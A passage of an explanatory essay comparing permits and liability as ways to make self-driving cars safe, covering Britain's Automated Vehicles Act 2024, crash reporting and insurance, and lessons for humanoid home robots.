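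Lobbying also suggests that verdicts worry Tesla. Florida's senate considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, which failed in committee in March 2026, and a firm that lobbies for Tesla had recently begun to work on the issue, 凤凰网 reports. However, a company that hopes for a law limiting its liability may spend less on making its cars safer.

The best evidence on whether permits or liability prevented more crashes would be internal records of design decisions, or a comparison of similar fleets in states with the same permit rules but different liability rules. Without either, we can reasonably conclude that permits have the most influence on the response to an incident, but not that they prevented more crashes than liability did.

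### Permission and liability in one Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires responsibility for a self-driving car to be assigned before it goes on the road. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, but they must take over when the car gives them a proper warning, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

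The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, fine the company and send inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame. Hiding safety information can be a crime, for senior managers as well as the company. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays victims when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so someone in Angulo's position would not have to spend six years arguing about a defect.

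The Act also sets a stricter safety standard than the one used in the American statistics. It requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", whereas Waymo's benchmark is an average that includes Americans who drive drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo has simulated an attentive, sober driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for that driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and sober.

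The Act would have dealt well with Cruise, which left out the most important part of a crash when reporting it. It would have helped Vasquez less, because a test car with a safety driver is not an authorised self-driving vehicle, so she would not have been immune. It would not have made Tesla responsible for McGee's driving either, because Autopilot needs supervision. But the Act does make it an offence to market such a system in a way that could confuse people into thinking it drives itself.

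The government plans to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how the complete system works. In June 2025 the government brought forward a permit scheme for pilot driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026.

### From cars to humanoids

Some lessons from driverless cars apply directly to humanoid robots. A company can send one fix to a whole fleet, but the first fix may fail, as Waymo found. Remote operators could also become moral crumple zones, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. 1X has said that its staff can guide its home robot, NEO, through chores it can't do alone. If an operator takes control two seconds before the robot drops a pan of boiling water, people will be tempted to blame the operator.

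The Californian regulator's rapid response would be much harder to copy for home robots. They have no operating permit that an official can restrict within a week, so US authorities would have to seek a recall, which a maker that disagreed could delay. Waymo also owns its robotaxis and can keep them all off the freeway, whereas a robot maker would have to disable part of a machine that a family has paid for and that someone may need to get out of bed.

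Almost every American state requires cars to carry liability insurance, so someone injured by a car can usually recover something even if the driver is poor. Few places, if any, require it for a robot at home. Companies must also report crashes of automated cars to the federal government, but no similar system records every fall or collision of a humanoid robot. The car reports have a large gap, because companies don't have to include mileage. To avoid the same gap, a rule for robots would have to cover hours of use near people as well as injuries.

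Human-like robots also have much less operating experience than driverless cars. Assuming, for illustration, an average speed of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 18 million hours without a driver, roughly 280 times as long as Agility's robots have worked behind barriers.

Even if robots worked millions of hours in homes, there would be no human injury rate to compare theirs with. Police forces have recorded human crashes for decades, but nobody counts how often cleaners, carers or visiting relatives knock over a child per hour of housework. If a maker announced one injury in every 2 million hours, a parent could not tell whether the robot was safer than the person it replaced.
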